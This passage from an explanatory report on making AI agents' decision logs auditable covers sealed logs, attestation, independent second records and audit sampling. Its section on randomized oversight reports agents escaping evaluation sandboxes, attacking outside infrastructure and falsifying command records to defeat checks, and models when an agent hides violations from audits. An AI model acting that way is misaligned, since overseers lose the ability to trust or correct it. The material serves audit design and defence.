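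A timestamp proves that the data existed by a certain time, but not that the events in the log happened then or that no other log exists. The insurer could write an honest log and a flattering one on 30 September, have both timestamped that evening, and show the auditor only the flattering one in December.

*Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) calls this a split-view attack. The operator shows one version of the log to the victim and another to everybody else, and each version is internally consistent. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) explains that the victim cannot detect the attack alone, because she would need to learn from someone other than the operator which checkpoints other people received. The paper gives this role to witnesses, which need very little computing power or storage. In a typical arrangement, a witness stores the last root it signed for a log and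 signs a new one only after a proof that the new log extends the old, so it would refuse to sign the second of the insurer's two logs.

Witnesses can collude with the operator, so it helps to have several. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) describes a system in which more than 3,000 participants check and sign each new entry, and up to 1,000 of them could collude without being able to rewrite the history or show two versions of it. In general, agreement of this kind needs 3f + 1 participants to tolerate f dishonest ones, so four witnesses could tolerate one. An insurer could find four fairly easily, for example its auditor, a consumer body and two competitors. AIREP's highest assurance class requires an independent note of this kind.

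The alternative is for the log's readers to compare the versions they have received, which engineers call gossip. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) formally analyses gossip for the public logs that record website certificates. With gossip, an operator who wants to hide an entry has to hide it from every reader who takes part. A dishonest operator could still break transparency for the monitor, the party that searches the log for suspicious entries, but gossip provides a way to detect the conflicting versions and trace them to the operator.

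### The price of an outside checkpoint

Agent Flight Recorder puts most of these parts together. Each event has eight fields, which cover:

- the action the model proposed
- the policy checks and their verdicts
- any human approval, including the prompt the approver saw
- what actually ran
- what changed as a result
- the documents and tool results that the agent used
- the versions of the code
- any agent that delegated the task

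The recorder chains the events, groups them into batches called epochs, and builds a Merkle tree over each epoch. It then hashes the tree's root, Mₜ, together with the previous epoch's value, Rₜ₋₁, to get a 32-byte value, Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁), where ‖ joins the two end to end. If someone deletes a whole epoch, the next epoch's value no longer matches the remaining record.

Only Rₜ leaves the operator's computers. The recorder publishes it on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly and no single company can rewrite. The operator must announce in advance which blockchain account it will use, and the first value published for an epoch is binding. A second value for the same epoch counts as evidence of misbehaviour.

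All this takes little time or money. Recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds, compared with 20.3 for plain logging, though closing an epoch took about 30 milliseconds. Bindschaedler and colleagues project a cost of $2.30 for 100,000 events on a low-cost network built on the Ethereum blockchain, with a checkpoint after every 100 events. On Ethereum itself, they project $6,885. Their workloads were mostly synthetic and the fees are assumptions, but an insurer could easily afford even a hundred times the lower figure.

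The insurer should set its checkpoints at fixed time intervals rather than every 100 events. At 10,000 queries a month, with one event per query, 100 events would take about seven hours to accumulate, and a forger could use that time. A checkpoint every five minutes means 8,640 a month, or about $20 at the projected price. The insurer may not need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a timestamping authority or a witnessed log may be cheaper and simpler where both sides can agree on one beforehand. An insurer and its regulator can surely do that. A blockchain makes more sense for a dispute between two companies whose agents have dealt with each other but which never agreed on an authority or log.

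They also recommend that an approval carry a cryptographic signature tying the approver to the particular action. The insurer's review screen could now write "R-06 approved" without R-06 being involved. If R-06 signed with a key on a personal security card, the software could no longer create a valid approval by itself. It could still misrepresent what R-06 was signing, so the recorder also keeps the prompt.

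Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly do not aim for completeness. An action that bypasses the recorder is never sealed, and its absence leaves no gap in the epoch. An operator can also delay publishing a checkpoint to gain time for a forgery, so someone has to check that checkpoints arrive on schedule.

### Checking the program that writes the entries

Sealing a log protects false entries as well as true ones. If the insurer's review screen added five minutes to the length of every review before recording it, the hash chain would protect the wrong times for as long as the log existed. The obvious remedy is to examine the program that writes the entries.

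An independent programmer can check the logging software by reading its source code, which nobody can do with a language model. At the insurer, they would look for a setting that turns logging off, a line that changes a value before storing it, and any way to send money before the entry is saved to disk. They would also check what happens when a write fails, because programmers often let a program continue silently after an error that seems unimportant. Agent Flight Recorder's prototype has about 1,500 lines of code, which a careful reviewer could read in a few days.

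An auditor can also test the logger with known events. Suppose they send 300 test questions through the ordinary customer channel, some above the payment limit, have a reviewer override a few, and then check that the log contains every expected entry. If the logger loses 1% of entries at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one will be missing (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If it loses one in a thousand, the chance is only 26%. Some of the tests should arrive at the same moment, since Jing's ledger lost records only when several programs wrote at once.

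Code review can find a rule that takes effect only once a year, which tests would probably miss. But the reviewer sees only the source code the insurer chose to hand over, while tests can reveal faults in the live system. A logger that detected test questions and handled them correctly would pass the tests even if it mishandled other questions, so the auditor should make the test questions look like those of ordinary users.

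The reviewer's source code may not be the code that is running. A compiler turns source code into the program that the computer executes, and the insurer could hand over source code for one program and run another. Reproducible builds help because the same source always produces the same program, byte for byte, so anyone can compile the source and compare digests. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, do this for a system that tests AI models. They publish the program image and the scripts that build it, so an outsider can rebuild the whole test environment.

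### Thompson's compiler

The compiler is also a program, and it may produce software that doesn't match the source code it was given. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how far this problem goes in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). His argument has three steps.

First, a program can print an exact copy of its own source code and carry any amount of extra material along with it.

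Second, a compiler can contain information that no longer appears in its source code. This can happen because compilers are often written in the language they compile. Thompson's example is "\v", the symbol for a vertical tab. A programmer first has to write in the compiler's source that "\v" means character number 11. After compiling that version, the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with "\v", because the existing compiler already translates "\v" to 11.

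The third step turns this into an attack. Thompson changed a compiler so that it added a secret password to the Unix login program when compiling it. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed, so he added a second change that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete both from the source. The secret password still worked, even though the source of both the login program and the compiler was clean.

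The same attack would work on the insurer's logger. A corrupted compiler could recognise the logging program and add an instruction to skip certain entries, and a review of the source code would not reveal the change. Reproducible builds wouldn't help if everyone who checked the build used the same compiler, since they would all produce the same corrupted program with matching digests. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". He added that similar tampering is harder to detect at lower levels, down to the microcode inside the processor.

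*Ken Thompson* (2016), a blog post about the lecture, mentions real examples of this, viruses that spread through the programming tools Delphi in 2009 and Xcode in 2015. It also links to a way to detect such attacks, called diverse double-compiling. The checker compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler matches its source, the second result should be byte-for-byte identical to the suspect compiler. A hidden change would show up as a difference, unless the unrelated compiler contained the same change.

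Thompson's argument shows that source review does not amount to proof. There is less reason to worry that an insurer would actually corrupt a compiler, because a company that wanted its reviews to look slower would have much easier options. The checks above close off many of those options.

### What attestation proves about a running logger

Even after the compiler passes, the auditor knows only that a good program exists. To learn whether the insurer's server is running it, they need hardware attestation, a signed statement from a chip about the software that the computer loaded. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, explains that a signed log cannot show this because the software under suspicion supplies every field, so "the witness is also the suspect". The signature proves which key signed the log, but not which program used the key.

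In a common arrangement, attestation works like this:

1. As the server starts, it computes a digest of each program before running it and adds the digest to a register in a security chip. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice.
2. The auditor sends the server a fresh random number.
3. The chip signs the register's contents together with that number, using a key that never leaves the chip.
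4. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the register with the value expected for the published program.

Sokolov tried this with a record of an agent's action. To bind the record to the computer's state, he added the digest of the action's outcome to the data that the chip signs. The check reported a mismatch when he changed the digest that stood for the model, and it rejected a replayed signature and a forged outcome. He used a software imitation of the chip and a stand-in for the model's digest, so the experiment shows that the protocol works as designed but does not test how well real hardware resists attack.

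If the insurer keeps the list of expected values, it can add the digest of a dishonest logger. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a design for public funding agencies, identifies the same conflict of interest. Its preferred arrangement is for a regulator or another independent body to hold the list. The funding agency would sign the list when it adopts the policy and publish it in a log that the agency cannot secretly change.

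Even with a sound chip and an independent list, attestation answers only part of what an auditor wants to know about the insurer's logger.

| Question | What attestation establishes |
|---|---|
| Which logging program did the server load? | The one with the published digest |
| Which settings did it use? | Only the settings included in the measurement |
| Which model wrote the draft? | Only a model that the insurer runs itself and measures |
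| Does the program log everything it receives? | Nothing; this takes code review and tests |
| Did every payment pass through the program? | Nothing, if another route to the payment system exists |
| Were the program's inputs true? | Nothing |

The logger's settings are easy to overlook. A logger set to keep only 5% of entries still runs the published program, so it will pass attestation if nobody measures the settings file. The design for funding agencies therefore measures the model's instructions, the scoring criteria and the security settings as well as the program.

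If the insurer uses a model that runs on a vendor's servers, no chip in the insurer's own server can measure it. Attestation could show which address the insurer's program contacted, but the only evidence for the log entry "Model 3.2" would still be the vendor's statement.

Attestation also describes the program only as it was when loaded, so an attacker who later exploits a flaw may change its behaviour without changing the digest. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, a system that addresses part of this problem by attesting whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorised job. Somebody still has to check the program that observes those actions.

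### Proving that a guardrail ran

The strongest current demonstrations verify a control as well as a log. They use an enclave, a protected area that the rest of the computer, including its operating system, cannot read or alter. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses one to prove that an agent's answer passed through a particular guardrail, a program that screens what the agent receives and produces.

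A public program wraps the guardrail, and the enclave measures this program as it loads. The developer then adds the agent, which stays secret and unmeasured. For each question, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and obtains a signed statement containing the wrapper's measurement and a digest of the question and answer. A user can check the statement without contacting the developer. In simulated attacks, the check detected all 10 changes to the guardrail's code, all 100 changes to the signed statement and all 100 changes to the answer.

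Answers took 25% to 38% longer inside the enclave than outside it, and producing the statement added about a tenth of a second. The rented server cost $0.192 an hour, or roughly $138 a month, instead of $0.0104 an hour.

For q-7316, a statement of this kind from the policy check would be better evidence than any line in the insurer's table. The auditor would know, without relying on the harness, that version 7 of the payment rule ran on this draft and returned "review". That would settle whether the control ran on this query, which is one of the five things people read into "a person reviews every large payment", but it would not show that R-06 looked at anything.

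A guardrail can also run and be wrong. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails Jin and colleagues used, recognised only 54% of the unsafe cases in their test. Because its code is public, a dishonest developer can test harmful answers against it until some get through. An agent that can run its own commands inside the enclave might also bypass the guardrail, so Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer add only text instructions, not executable code. They say that nobody should advertise the result as proof of safety.

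*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to everything an agent does in the outside world. In the paper's system, Omega, agents run at the lowest of three hardware privilege levels. A trusted program above them intercepts each call to a tool or another agent, checks it against a policy and writes it to a sealed log. The hardware prevents the agents from tampering with that program.

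This arrangement is cryptography's best answer to the problem of missing entries. Suppose the insurer puts the only key that can order payments inside an attested program, and code review confirms that the program writes an entry before it uses the key. Then the assistant cannot pay a claim without leaving a record. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose something similar as future work, and note that it lets outsiders check for themselves instead of trusting the operator. The arrangement covers only payments that need that key.

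### How much trust remains

All of this depends on hardware that a policyholder cannot inspect, and on the manufacturer designing the chip properly and protecting its signing keys. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in secure hardware, and manufacturers have issued fixes. An attestation can include the version of the chip's internal software, so the auditor can refuse a server with a known flaw. Omega's threat model excludes physical attacks and attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. Sokolov concludes that hardware attestation shifts the need for trust without removing it.

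Each step makes cheating harder and leaves fewer people able to do it. That is the best reply to a sceptic, who could say that this is Thompson's regress again, with the chip in place of the compiler. With an ordinary log file, a policyholder has to trust everyone at the insurer who can edit the file, up to the day of the hearing. With an outside checkpoint every five minutes, a forger has to act within five minutes. Nobody at the insurer had a reason to forge the entries for q-7316 in September, and although somebody might have one by December, it would be too late to forge them then.

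Verifying the logger has a similar effect on planned dishonesty. To falsify entries as it writes them, the insurer has to either change code that outsiders read and rebuild or tamper with the hardware. If it rents its servers from a cloud company, it doesn't have physical access to the chip and would need that company's help to tamper with it.

Defenders of this view also argue, with good reason, that an auditor can verify a logger's 1,500 lines of code, which compute digests and write to a disk, but not a model with billions of parameters. The logger depends on a far larger operating system and programming language, but thousands of other organisations use and examine those too. The logger is also cheap to protect, because it does so little computing that the insurer could put it in an enclave and leave the model outside. Running a model in an enclave is much more expensive. In 2025, Schnabl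 and colleagues paid $5.80 per 100,000 tokens to run a language model in an enclave without a graphics processor, against $0.12 for the same model on an ordinary graphics processor.

Even then, the log is evidence only of what reached the logger, which would not include a payment that an employee sent by hand from the payment system's own screen.

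## The view that someone else must keep a second record

A payment that an employee sends by hand leaves no entry in the insurer's decision log, but it appears on the insurer's bank statement. The bank keeps its records for its own purposes, and nobody at the insurer can edit them. An auditor who compares the statement with the log will find the payment without examining a compiler or a chip.

Zhao and colleagues argue that an operator's own log, however well it is sealed, can never prove that something happened every time. Their short proof shows what a second record must add.

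### A claim that an auditor can settle

Zhao and colleagues begin with the wording of the claim. It must specify the policy version, scope, records with named writers, and decision rule before anyone reaches a verdict, and the auditor must be able to obtain the records. A claim such as "Our agent is safe" fails these requirements before anyone opens a log. The idea comes from ISAE 3000, an assurance standard under which practitioners check that the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable before they accept the work. Settling the decision rule early also prevents an operator who discovers an awkward payment from arguing afterward that it wasn't "large".

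The claim an auditor can check is often narrower than the one a firm makes in public. In the paper's teaching case, a firm states that "a person approves every external email". The rewritten claim is that the agent's external emails with attachments in March complied with version 3 of policy P-7. It leaves out emails without attachments and lets one approval cover a batch. A similar claim about the insurer's payments above €2,500 would leave out €4,000 that the assistant paid as two payments of €2,000. Anyone who hears that an auditor supported a claim should ask for its exact wording.

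The auditor can reach three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the required records establish that at least one action within its scope broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every such action, and each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. Nian and colleagues had already shown that a missing field can make a single action undecidable. A claim about a whole month may be undecidable even when every field in the log is filled in, because some actions may have no entry.

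### Two Septembers with the same log

In the proof's simple model, the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may leave out actions but never invents them. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party cannot alter or forge those entries.

The log could be the same whether or not every payment above €2,500 in September had an approval. If the assistant made 250 such payments and a reviewer approved them all, the log would have 250 entries. It would have the same 250 entries if the assistant had also paid out €9,000 that nobody approved and the harness had written no entry for it.

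An auditor who has only the log sees the same file in both cases, so anyone applying a consistent rule must give both the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong for the month with the €9,000 payment and "contradicted" would be wrong for the other, so the auditor can avoid error only by answering "undecidable".

The same construction works for any log that appears to support the claim, because one can always imagine an extra unapproved payment with no entry. More detailed entries would not help, and neither would signatures, hash chains or outside checkpoints, since the two files are identical and so have the same digests.

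Auditors rarely demand certainty. If the insurer's logger has passed a code review and recorded several hundred test questions correctly, a hidden €9,000 payment becomes less likely, and the log is reasonable evidence that there was none. But this confidence comes from the tests of the logger and can't be gained by rereading the log.

People who favour cryptography have a stronger reply, which is to use an attested program that holds the only payment key and writes an entry before using it. The proof allows for this, because Zhao and colleagues say that support requires evidence ruling out an unrecorded violation, and that an independent record is one way to provide it. An attested program that the insurer cannot secretly change is arguably a second writer, even though it runs on the insurer's server. The remaining disagreement is about whether the program holds the only key, since the auditor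 still needs the bank's records to check that no other key exists.

### One exception is enough

Refuting the claim takes much less evidence. Suppose the bank's records show a €9,000 payment made with the assistant's own credentials, and an independently kept approval log, complete for the relevant period, has no approval for it. If these records are accurate, the claim is false whatever else happened in September, even though 250 other payments were approved.

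The approval log has to be complete because the violation is a missing approval. If the log has a gap of an hour, somebody may have approved the payment in that hour. The log must also go back to the earliest time anyone could have approved the payment, which may be weeks before it was made. If the rule were "never pay more than €8,000", the payment alone would show the violation and the auditor would not need the approval log.

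A policyholder's lawyer has to find only one bad payment, but the insurer has to produce records that would have revealed any bad payment.

The model assumes that an exception happened even if it appears only in the harness's log. That entry might be false, since Dai and colleagues include fabricated entries among the faults a harness can introduce. The model also treats an approval from a signed-in account as the account holder's own, which is wrong if R-06 has given a colleague the password.

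### The email case

In the teaching case, an agent may read one folder of documents, summarise and email them. Policy P-7 requires every external email with an attachment to fall within a grant, a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's digest. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email. The auditor can draw on three records: the agent's own log, the authorisation server's list of grants, and the mail gateway's record of deliveries. Zhao and colleagues examine five states of the evidence, labelled A to E.

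In State A, the auditor has only the configuration. It shows that the firm set up an approval step and that the agent may email any domain, although its task involves one outside lawyer. This is a reason for the firm to tighten the agent's permissions, but the auditor cannot determine whether the claim about March is true, because a configuration contains no emails.

In State B, the agent's log lists a grant, g-5531, for email tx-19. At 10:02:11, the authorisation server recorded that the user Alvarez had approved that grant for the same recipient and attachment. Four seconds later, the gateway recorded the delivery and computed a matching digest. This email met the policy, but the auditor would have to match every other delivery in March before supporting the claim.

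Email tx-23, sent to a press address, is in state C. Alvarez confirmed it only in the agent's chat window. The gateway delivered it, but the server's complete list of grants has none that covers it. This email alone contradicts the claim about March.

In State D, the agent's entry for tx-31 lists no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to the other records. The firm also lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. The verdict on this email is "undecidable" because Alvarez may have approved it during that hour. Zhao and colleagues tell auditors to report the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping, but they don't settle who should bear the uncertainty when records are incomplete. If a lost log always leads to "undecidable", an operator with something to hide has a reason to lose it. A regulator or customer might sensibly agree beforehand that gaps beyond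 a certain length count against the operator.

In State E, the agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. Perhaps the agent sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the logger lost the entry, or an employee was using the agent's account. Since no outsider held a checkpoint, somebody may also have rewritten the whole chain. The verdict on the fourth email stays undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program, shows who sent it. The firm could have avoided part of this problem by giving the agent an account that no person uses.

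Nobody ran an agent for this case, and the method is untested. Zhao and colleagues propose a trial in which researchers plant known violations, delete some fields and records, re-sign the shortened log, and count how often auditors reach the right verdict.

### A confirmation and a grant

The verdict on tx-23 holds even though Alvarez apparently clicked "confirm", because the agent's own interface showed the question, received the click and wrote the entry. Faulty or compromised software could write the same entry without a click, or show Alvarez one attachment and send another.

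To approve a grant, Alvarez signs in to the authorisation server, which another team runs, and approves a particular recipient and attachment. The server records the approval and issues a signed token that the agent can present but cannot create. If the firm set the gateway to refuse any email without this token, the check would prevent unapproved emails as well as reveal them.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has a draft on this subject called *AI Identity Management System* (AIMS). Zhao and colleagues quote its September 2026 version, under which local confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and need to be tied to a grant from the authorisation server. AIMS builds on OAuth, a common standard for giving one program limited access to another. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026), by Kasselman,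 Lombardo and Rosomakho, who also helped write AIMS, had already proposed extending such standards to agents instead of inventing new protocols. A firm that already runs an OAuth server may therefore have much of what it needs.

AIMS sets seven minimum log fields, which include the requested action but not details such as the recipient. A log could meet the minimum by recording the action as just "send email", and an auditor could not match that entry to a grant for one particular address. AIMS is also still a draft and creates no legal duty.

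By this standard, R-06's approval of q-7316 is only a confirmation, because the insurer's review screen recorded it. It would be a grant if R-06 approved "€3,800 to this account number" on a server outside the claims department's control, and the payment system paid only with the resulting token.

### Who can be a second writer

Several parties already handle part of what an AI system does, and each could keep a record of its part.

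| Second writer | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation server | Who signed in, what they approved and when | Whether the action followed; actions taken without a grant |
| Mail or payment gateway | What left, when and to whom | Why it left; anything sent by another route |
| Model provider | Each call to its model, with the time and the account used | What the harness did with the answer; calls to other providers |
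| Operating-system monitor | Programs started, files opened, network connections made | The meaning of an action, such as whether a payment was correct |

No row of the table covers the claim that a person approved every large payment. To check it, the auditor needs both the gateway's record of which payments went out and the authorisation server's record of which approvals exist. The model provider's record shows whether the assistant handled questions that never reached the log.

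An operating-system monitor records more of the agent's behaviour than the others do, including files the agent deletes without telling anyone. But it usually runs on the operator's machine, so the insurer may control it even if the agent can't.

Zhao and colleagues advise operators to send every consequential action through a component that the agent does not control, and to compare its record routinely with the agent's. They cite an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28 planted faults and a hash chain flagged none. They also advise buyers offered "tamper-proof logs" to ask which record the agent does not write. To limit the loss of privacy, the second record should hold only the fields needed for the verdict. For example, an insurer's bank needs the amount and the account number, but not the policyholder's description of the flooded kitchen.

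### Twelve calls too many

Suppose the model provider bills the insurer for 10,012 calls in September, while the log has 10,000 records. If the harness makes exactly one call per query, at least 12 calls have no record. The bill is fairly good evidence of how many calls were made, because the provider wants payment for every call and the insurer has a reason to dispute any charge for a call it did not make.

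But subtraction gives only the minimum number of calls without a record. The insurer's auditor should match individual calls to records, perhaps by an identifier that the provider returns with each answer. Suppose 9,995 match, leaving 17 calls with no record and 5 records with no call. Subtraction would show only 12 missing records, because the 5 unmatched records offset 5 of the unmatched calls.

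The 17 calls may be harmless. A developer may have tested something with the live account, or the harness may have repeated a call after a network error, in which case the assumption of one call per query was wrong. But the logger may also have dropped entries, or another program may have been answering customers without any log. The 5 records may exist because the harness reused stored answers, or because somebody made them up. The auditor has to investigate each case.

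Reconciliation therefore has to run in both directions. Checking each billed call against the log reveals missing entries, and checking each log entry against the bill reveals entries for calls that may never have happened. ISA 315, a financial auditing standard, makes the same distinction between completeness and occurrence.

Even a perfect match between the log and the bill would show only that the log has a record of each model call. The bill would be the same whether or not anyone had reviewed the payments.

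### What a sample of 300 can show

A computer can match 10,012 identifiers in seconds. If the provider only lets the auditor look up calls one at a time, or the auditor wants to compare the full text of each answer by hand, the auditor can check a random sample to estimate an upper limit on the number of missing entries.

The auditor draws 300 calls at random from the provider's list and looks for each one in the insurer's log. Suppose all 300 are there. If 1% of the listed calls were missing from the log, a sample of 300 would include none of them only about 4.9% of the time, as with the 300 test questions. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the calls are missing.

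If all n sampled calls have entries, the upper limit p solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For large samples, p is roughly 3/n, so lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 calls. If one of the 300 calls has no entry, the limit rises from about 1% to about 1.6%.

A limit of 1% still allows about 100 unrecorded calls in September. A sample of 300 would miss all 17 unrecorded calls in the example about 60% of the time. For large payments, where a single omission could be serious, the auditor should match every payment on the bank's list.

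The auditor also has to draw the sample from the provider's list. If the auditor draws 300 entries from the insurer's log and checks that they are in the log, all 300 will be there, even if the insurer recorded only half its queries. An auditor could make this mistake because the log is the list that the operator hands over, and "we tested 300 records and found no gaps" looks good in a report. Entries drawn from the log can help test the log's accuracy, provided the auditor compares them with something else.

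The auditor should choose the sample, and the insurer should deposit a checkpoint of its log with an outsider before learning which calls the auditor chose. Otherwise, an employee could see the 300 identifiers and add the missing entries to the log.

### Agents that hide the evidence

The same precautions matter when the agent itself might misbehave. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, model an agent that understands how its provider audits and scores it, and can hide what it did. They start from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 result that people are deterred from misconduct when the expected penalty exceeds the gain, so an inspector can check rarely if the penalty is large enough. There is a limit to how much money a person can lose, but an AI provider writes the agent's training objective and can make the penalty in it very large.

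Concealment changes this. In an invented example, an agent gains 10 points from a forbidden shortcut and loses 100 if an audit exposes it. Hiding the shortcut takes effort worth 2 points and halves the chance that an audit finds the evidence.

- With audits of 1% of actions, the expected penalty is 1 point. Hiding would save only half a point, so the agent takes the shortcut openly.
- With audits of 10%, the expected penalty is 10 points. Hiding cuts it to 5, and the shortcut now costs 7 points in all, including the effort. The agent still comes out ahead, so it takes the shortcut and hides it.

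An agent that gained only 5 points from the shortcut would have taken it at the lower audit rate but not at the higher one. More auditing therefore prevents some violations and makes the remaining ones harder to find. An auditor who sees fewer violations after auditing more often cannot tell from that drop alone how much behaviour has improved.

If some evidence always survives, the provider can go back to rare audits and raise the penalty. With a 1% audit rate and a penalty of 2,000 points, even a hidden shortcut carries an average loss of 12 points, so the agent gives it up. But if 2 points of effort can erase all the evidence, the shortcut takes only those 2 points, no matter how large the penalty or how frequent the audits.

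Gans and Holden conclude that rare audits can deter every type of agent in their model if evidence survives concealment and the agent cannot learn in advance what the provider will audit. If agents can erase evidence, the provider has to make violations less rewarding or concealment harder. A record that the agent has no permission to change makes concealment harder.

They apply this to an incident in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped their network restrictions and broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to exploit particular weaknesses and submit strings of text, called flags, as proof. Many had already obtained the flags by unauthorised means but kept attacking other systems. The published description of the test had led them to expect a check on how they had obtained the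 flags, and they looked for ways to defeat it. OpenAI's grader did not check this. According to an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood, some agents developed ways to make a record of computer commands appear to show different actions from the ones they had taken.

An agent may also cheat because it gets nothing for stopping. Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* describes the paper's example of an impossible task that earns credit only on completion. If the worst penalty is losing that credit, an agent that breaks the rules ends up no worse off than one that stops. Credit for reporting that it cannot finish safely would give the agent a reason to stop.

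The paper is theoretical, has not been peer reviewed, and does not test these remedies in a company's network. A trained model may not respond to penalties as predictably as the agent in the equations. The Hugging Face incident shows, however, that agents sometimes tamper with records when they expect an inspection, which is a good reason to keep one copy beyond their reach.

### When the second writer is not independent

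In the email case, the firm's identity team exports the list of grants and its IT department exports the delivery log. Neither team runs the agent, so both count as independent in the model. But a client whose confidential document went to the press would see three departments of the same firm, all of which might prefer to have no record of the fourth email.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades an auditor's independence from 0 to 3. Someone who reviews their own work gets 0, someone in the same reporting line gets 1, and a separate organisation that the audited party pays gets 2. A grade of 3 requires a third party to appoint and pay the auditor, who must also have enforceable access. The scale works reasonably well for record-keepers too. The insurer's finance department would get 1 and a monitoring company 2. A bank would also get 2 because the insurer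 pays its fees, but that seems too low for a company that needs accurate accounts for its own business.

Access matters as well as ownership. According to the same paper, an operator with access to the host computer can rewrite a provider's logs. If the insurer's administrators can edit the payment system's database, that database is not a useful second record, no matter who is formally responsible for it.

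Two records can also be missing the same entries without anyone having falsified them. If the harness and the payment system each lose 1% of their entries independently, both will lose the same entry about once in 10,000. But if they send their entries through a shared message queue that loses 1%, both will lose the same 100 in every 10,000, and the two records will match perfectly. Before trusting such a match, the auditor should find out whether one record is a copy of the other, or whether both depend on the same component.

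Automated auditors have this problem as well. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes an auditing agent whose findings pass through the infrastructure under audit. If someone has compromised that agent, it could issue a properly signed finding that misrepresents the evidence, and who should check the agent remains an open question. An auditor can at least collect the bank's records directly from the bank rather than from a folder the insurer prepared.

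Outright collusion is also possible. A monitoring company might delete an embarrassing entry to keep a large customer. Collusion is less likely when the second writer needs the record for its own business. For instance, if the model provider removed the 12 extra calls from its accounts, it would also lose the payment for them.

Even a good second record does not help a policyholder who cannot get it. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) reports that claimants often settle or lose AI-related cases because the decisive facts are inside proprietary models, platform logs and protected databases. The insurer could require access for its auditor in its contract with the model provider, but a policyholder has no contract with the provider.

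### Actions that never cross the boundary

A second record-keeper can record only what reaches it. The bank will have a record of every payment from the insurer's account, including the one the employee sent by hand, but not of a claim that the assistant wrongly refused, because no money moved. The bank would therefore have nothing to support the policyholder who complained in December about a refusal. She might have the assistant's message in her inbox, and the model provider might have a record of the call to the model, but neither would show whether the refusal had gone to a reviewer.

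The insurer could close part of this gap by sending every final answer, including refusals, through a gateway that another organisation runs. The gateway would keep a count of refusals that the claims department could not reduce. An outside authorisation server could do the same for approvals. But neither would record R-06's reading of the draft, because nothing passes through a gateway in the nine seconds between opening the item and pressing the button.

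## The view that a recorded approval is not yet oversight

Suppose the insurer follows all the advice so far. Its log has an entry for every query, an outside witness keeps the checkpoints, the bank's statement matches, and R-06 signed the approval of q-7316 on a server that another organisation runs. An auditor can then be confident that R-06 approved a payment of €3,800 at 10:09:40. But if R-06 did not know what to look for, or had no real power to refuse, it would be odd to say that R-06 was overseeing the assistant.

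A log records events, but oversight depends partly on what a person could have done. If R-06 could have stopped the payment but chose not to, there was no event for a program to record.

### What Article 14 asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things the system must enable an overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

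| The overseer must be able to | Trace that a log could hold | What the trace leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Training completed; visits to a monitoring screen | Whether R-06 knows which claims the assistant tends to get wrong |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | A warning on the review screen | Whether R-06 still notices the warning |
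| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation that R-06 opened | What R-06 took it to mean |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Each override | Whether R-06 could have refused a draft that R-06 approved |
| Intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop | Each use or test of the stop button | Whether R-06 could have reached the button in time |

A log can contain only indirect signs of an overseer's understanding and awareness. It can show much more clearly that the overseer had the power to override or stop the system, but only if someone used that power.

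Because the article concerns abilities, a nine-second approval does not prove a breach. R-06 may have had good information and full authority and simply not bothered. Nor would a half-hour review prove compliance if the refuse button did nothing. Article 26 separately requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and a staff file is a better place to look for those than a decision log. (Like the logging duties, Article 14 does not apply yet and probably won't cover household claims.)

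For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The log must identify both people, but their names do not show that the second person reached a view before seeing the first person's answer.

Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, it matters whether a human took part at all, because the article restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), which classifies the roles people play around AI systems, argues that an overseer under Article 14 of the AI Act stands outside the chain of decisions and can intervene without taking part in each one. By that definition R-06 isn't an overseer, because no large payment is supposed to leave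 without R-06's approval. The overseer would be someone like a claims manager who watches the cases as a whole and can halt the assistant.

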